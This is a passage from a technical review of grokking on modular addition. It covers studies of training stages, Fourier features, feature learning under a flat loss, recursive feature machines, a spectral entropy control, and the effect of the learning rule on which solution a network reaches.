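The network first memorized its training pairs. By the end of this stage, around step 2,200, most of its hidden units already had a dominant frequency, with noise at the others. Test accuracy was about 70%, but only because the network treats $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ identically. It answered a held-out pair correctly if the training set contained the same pair in reverse order, and failed otherwise. About 72% of held-out pairs should have their reverse in the training set, which accounts for the 70%.

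In the second stage, the test loss fell sharply while the weight norm kept growing. The dominant frequencies grew further and the others shrank, which He and colleagues attribute to the loss and weight decay acting together. From about step 10,000, the weight norm fell and test accuracy slowly approached 100%. They attribute this last stage to weight decay alone, because little training loss remained.

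The timing supports an account in which late training cleans up features that already exist. However, He and colleagues inferred the causes from the norms and frequencies, and did not test them by turning off weight decay partway through training. They also did not track the normalized margin.

### Deriving the waves from the data

He and colleagues analyzed the weights in terms of waves because earlier researchers had found them in trained networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the waves from the training data. When the weights are small, the leading part of the gradient depends on how often each second number occurs with each answer, given the first number. On the full table, if the first number is $x$, every second number $y$ has the answer $y+x$. As a matrix, this relation is a shift by $x$. Shifts by different amounts commute, so they share a set of eigenvectors,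 which are the Fourier waves.

The gradient therefore separates into one system of equations for each frequency. If $\hat u_r$, $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$ are the parts of a hidden unit's two lists of input weights and its output weights at frequency $r$, then

$$\frac{d\hat u_r}{dt}\approx C\,\hat w_r\,\overline{\hat v_r}-\lambda\hat u_r,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant and the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The equations for $\hat v_r$ and $\hat w_r$ have the same structure.

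Weight decay now sets a threshold for growth. A frequency's growth depends on a product of two small amplitudes, so it weakens as weight decay shrinks them. How long a frequency would need to take off without weight decay depends on its starting weights. If this time is too long compared with $1/\lambda$, weight decay prevents the frequency from growing.

The experiments used 80% of the addition table for training, with random labels on 10% of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label but got none of the test pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it fitted almost every label and generalized. At 0.0005, it did not fit the random labels, so its margin on the training set was negative, but it still generalized. At 0.001, it failed to learn.

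The derivation bounds the average size of the sampling error in the gradient when the table is incomplete or noisy. The derivation applies only while the weights are small, so it does not predict how long the delay lasts.

| Result | Kind of evidence | Role of the margin | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: one frequency wins in each unit | Proof, full table | Average margin, for tiny weights | None |
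| He and colleagues: three stages | Measurement, 75% of the table | Not measured | Strong |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics*: waves follow from the data | Derivation for small weights | None | Threshold for growth |

### Features that change while the training loss is flat

In these accounts, the features form while the weights are small or the loss is still falling. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* whether a network can learn better features while its training loss stays nearly constant and well above zero. The loss can be high even when every prediction is right, because it also depends on the network's confidence.

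They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 512 units on addition modulo 31, with 768 training pairs and 193 held-out pairs. They used development runs to choose the settings and a window from step 4,500 to step 12,000, and fixed both before training 20 new networks, each with its own starting weights and training set.

In every run, the training loss stayed at about 1.5 within the window, compared with 3.4 for uniform guessing, and varied by less than 8%. The model classified every training pair correctly at every step of the window, while its features and held-out accuracy changed greatly.

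| | Step 4,500 | Step 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Norm of the hidden layer's weights | 128.9–130.5 | 57.4–57.7 |

The Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in the hidden values that depends only on the sum $a+b$. It rose mainly because the rest of the variation shrank. The total variation fell to about a fifth of its earlier size, while the part that depends on the sum grew by only 22 to 31%. This resembles the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described.

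To find out when the features became useful, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the hidden values by ridge regression, using only the training pairs. They never put this layer into the network. At step 6,500, it classified at least 90% of the held-out pairs correctly in every run. The networks themselves reached 90% only between steps 9,631 and 11,665, so the hidden layer contained enough information to generalize more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer used it.

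Lyu and Li's theorem on rising margins does not apply here because, with 768 examples, it requires a loss below about 0.0009, which these networks have not reached. Their features differ clearly from those of the max-margin network with squared units, which has a Fourier fraction of 0.4. The comparison is inexact because these networks use ReLU units.

The margins may still have grown considerably relative to the size of the weights, even though the loss stayed flat. The hidden layer's norm fell by more than half and the output layer's stayed at about 5, while the average confidence on the training pairs hardly changed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did not track this normalized margin, so their experiment shows that features can form without a falling loss, but not whether they can form without a rising normalized margin.

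### The role of the update rule

The flat loss depends on an unusual training method. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan gave every step a fixed length, apart from weight decay, so the steps did not shrink with the gradient. For the hidden layer, they decomposed the negative gradient as $U\Sigma Z^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the positive singular values, and used the step direction

$$\frac{UZ^\top}{\sqrt r},$$

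with $r$ the number of these singular values. The hidden weights therefore move equally far along every singular direction, however weak the gradient is there. This is a version of the Muon optimizer without momentum. For the output layer, they divided the gradient by its length.

Deeper networks still generalized when the hidden-layer rule was replaced with a fixed-length gradient that keeps the original singular values in proportion, but their loss kept falling as held-out accuracy rose. The hidden-layer rule is therefore important for the flat loss but not for generalization.

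Even with the special rule, the loss in the 20 main runs fell by 1.5 to 3.4% while held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore designed a test modulo 23 in which a run passed only if it reached 90% accuracy with no net fall in the loss. They required at least 18 of 20 runs to pass, and only 10 did. When a second test lowered the accuracy threshold to 50%, all 20 passed. Results were weaker for larger primes, and with one hidden layer, no run modulo 47, 61 or 101 met their criterion for flat-loss learning.

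A one-block transformer trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 113 gave a more extreme result. Its scores included a multiplier that slowly shrank during training. In all 10 runs, held-out accuracy rose to at least 99.9% while the model still got every training pair right. The training loss increased by a median of 33% during this rise, but with a fixed multiplier it fell.

The separate output layer was a less reliable guide in the transformer. It lagged behind the network's own predictions because ridge regression treated all 56 frequencies alike, while the network used only 7 to 13. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted the layer to the 8 strongest frequencies, it was again ahead of the network.

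### Theorems from constructed starting weights

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that features can improve and held-out accuracy can rise while the loss stays nearly flat. Both of their theorems start from specially constructed weights.

The first theorem covers primes $p \ge 101$. The training set contains the pairs for which $b-a$ is a nonzero square modulo $p$, just under half the addition table. The network starts with one group of hidden units that classifies the training pairs correctly by a small margin. A second group acts only on held-out pairs and pushes the predictions for those pairs towards wrong answers. As this second group decays, held-out accuracy rises from 0 to 100%, while the loss stays within about 0.02 of $\log p$. The Fourier fraction rises by almost 0.1, mostly because a third group, which does not affect the predictions, also decays.

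The second theorem uses a random 80% of the table and allows the loss to stay near any positive level, however small. The network becomes accurate only at a prescribed later time, although refitting its output layer gives accurate predictions from the first step. But the starting features can already represent every function on the table, and the construction needs $p^2(p-1)^2$ hidden units, or about 102 million for $p=101$.

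The theorems show that generalization can be delayed while the loss stays flat under this update rule, but not that training from random weights ever reaches the constructed starting points. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks with 512 hidden units from random weights on the first theorem's training set modulo 101, the refitted layer reached 100% held-out accuracy, but the networks reached only 25 to 47% within 40,000 steps.

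### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emergence in non-neural models* that modular addition can produce grokking without neural networks or gradient descent. They used recursive feature machines, which are kernel predictors that repeatedly revise their measure of similarity. In each round, a kernel predictor $f$ fits the training data. The method then computes

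$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the input. This matrix records the input directions to which the predictions are most sensitive. The next round uses $M$ to give these directions more weight when it measures the similarity between two inputs.

The training loss is zero in every round, but test accuracy stays near zero for several rounds and then rises quickly to 100%. Meanwhile, $M$ gradually develops blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the previous one. The eigenvectors of these blocks are Fourier waves, as in the derivation from data statistics. Mallinar and colleagues showed theoretically how kernels with these features can perform modular addition through Fourier transforms.

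This experiment lacks much of what the margin explanation relies on, since it has no network weights to shrink and no cross-entropy loss that keeps favoring larger margins. The features still have to change. The kernel bound of Mohamadi and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes a kernel that does not depend on the labels, and each new kernel in this experiment depends on them through $M$. Feature learning can therefore produce late generalization on this task without a drift towards a max-margin network, although neural networks might still generalize through such a drift.

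### A control for the weight norm

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to separate changes in the features from changes in the weight norm. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs modulo 97. To describe its features, they took the covariance matrix of the values just before the output layer. If $q_k$ is the share of the total variance along the $k$-th of $d$ principal directions, the normalized spectral entropy is

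$$H=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_k q_k\log q_k.$$

This measure is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and 0 when a single direction contains all of it. During training, it fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.61 when the networks generalized. As it fell, the main directions came to resemble Fourier waves of the sum, and the average correlation between the measure and this resemblance was −0.82.

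Truong and colleagues then interfered with this process by mixing 10% of another example's hidden values into those of each example before computing the loss, which keeps the variance spread over more directions. The average time to generalize rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. In a further experiment that also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the unmodified runs, 28 of 30 networks generalized, after 22,664 steps on average.

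The control shows that a normal weight norm is not enough for generalization at the normal time. It doesn't isolate the entropy as the cause, because the mixing also changes the loss and its gradients, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't rule out the margin as the cause, because they matched the weight norm but not the normalized margin. The mixing probably affects the margins directly, since the mixed-in values usually come from an example with a different answer.

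The entropy is also an imperfect warning sign. Truong and colleagues set their critical value to 0.609, the average entropy at the moment of generalization. Individual runs generalized at values from 0.584 to 0.654, so some generalized before crossing the critical value.

Low entropy does not guarantee generalization either. In a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that the transformer's architecture accounts for the difference. Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, since Swaroop and several others trained fully connected networks that generalized on modular addition.

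### How the learning rule changes the solution

*Grokking Can Be Steered* examines whether the training method affects which solution a network reaches. The experiments used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31. To estimate how many units in the first layer contribute to the solution, the researchers used the lengths $a_j$ of the units' outgoing weights:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

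This number is 256 if all units have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one unit has nonzero outgoing weights. With Adam and ordinary backpropagation, it was about 154. When the researchers rescaled the gradient of each unit's incoming weights to the same length for every unit, it rose to about 254.

Both kinds of network used the same Fourier method. Their average margins and weight norms differed by only a few percent, while average test accuracy was 99.8% for the ordinary networks and 97.6% for the others. Networks can therefore distribute the computation very differently and still have similar margins relative to their weights. These margins were averaged over examples, so the smallest margins may not match.

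The difference arises during the delay. When the ordinary networks first fitted their training data, nearly all hidden units had similar outgoing weights. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective number of hidden units had fallen to between about 150 and 170. The researchers trace this drop to the balance between each unit's gradient and weight decay, in which only units with strong gradients keep their weights. When they reduced weight decay for units with weak gradients, nearly all units stayed in use, even though the gradients were unchanged.

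After a network had generalized, switching to equal gradients spread the computation over more than 95% of the units within 300 passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The distribution of the computation can therefore still change after the Fourier features have formed.

Networks trained with feedback alignment or sign-SGD fitted the training data, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Feedback alignment replaces the weights in the backward pass with fixed random ones, and sign-SGD keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient.

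The norm of the weights remaining in directions that do not affect the training answers averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the learning rules that generalized, and ranged from 26 to 135 for those that only memorized. This difference is consistent with the idea that weight decay has to remove these weights after the network fits the training data, and that some learning signals keep adding them back. Among runs with the same learning rule, however, the norm did not predict which ones would generalize.
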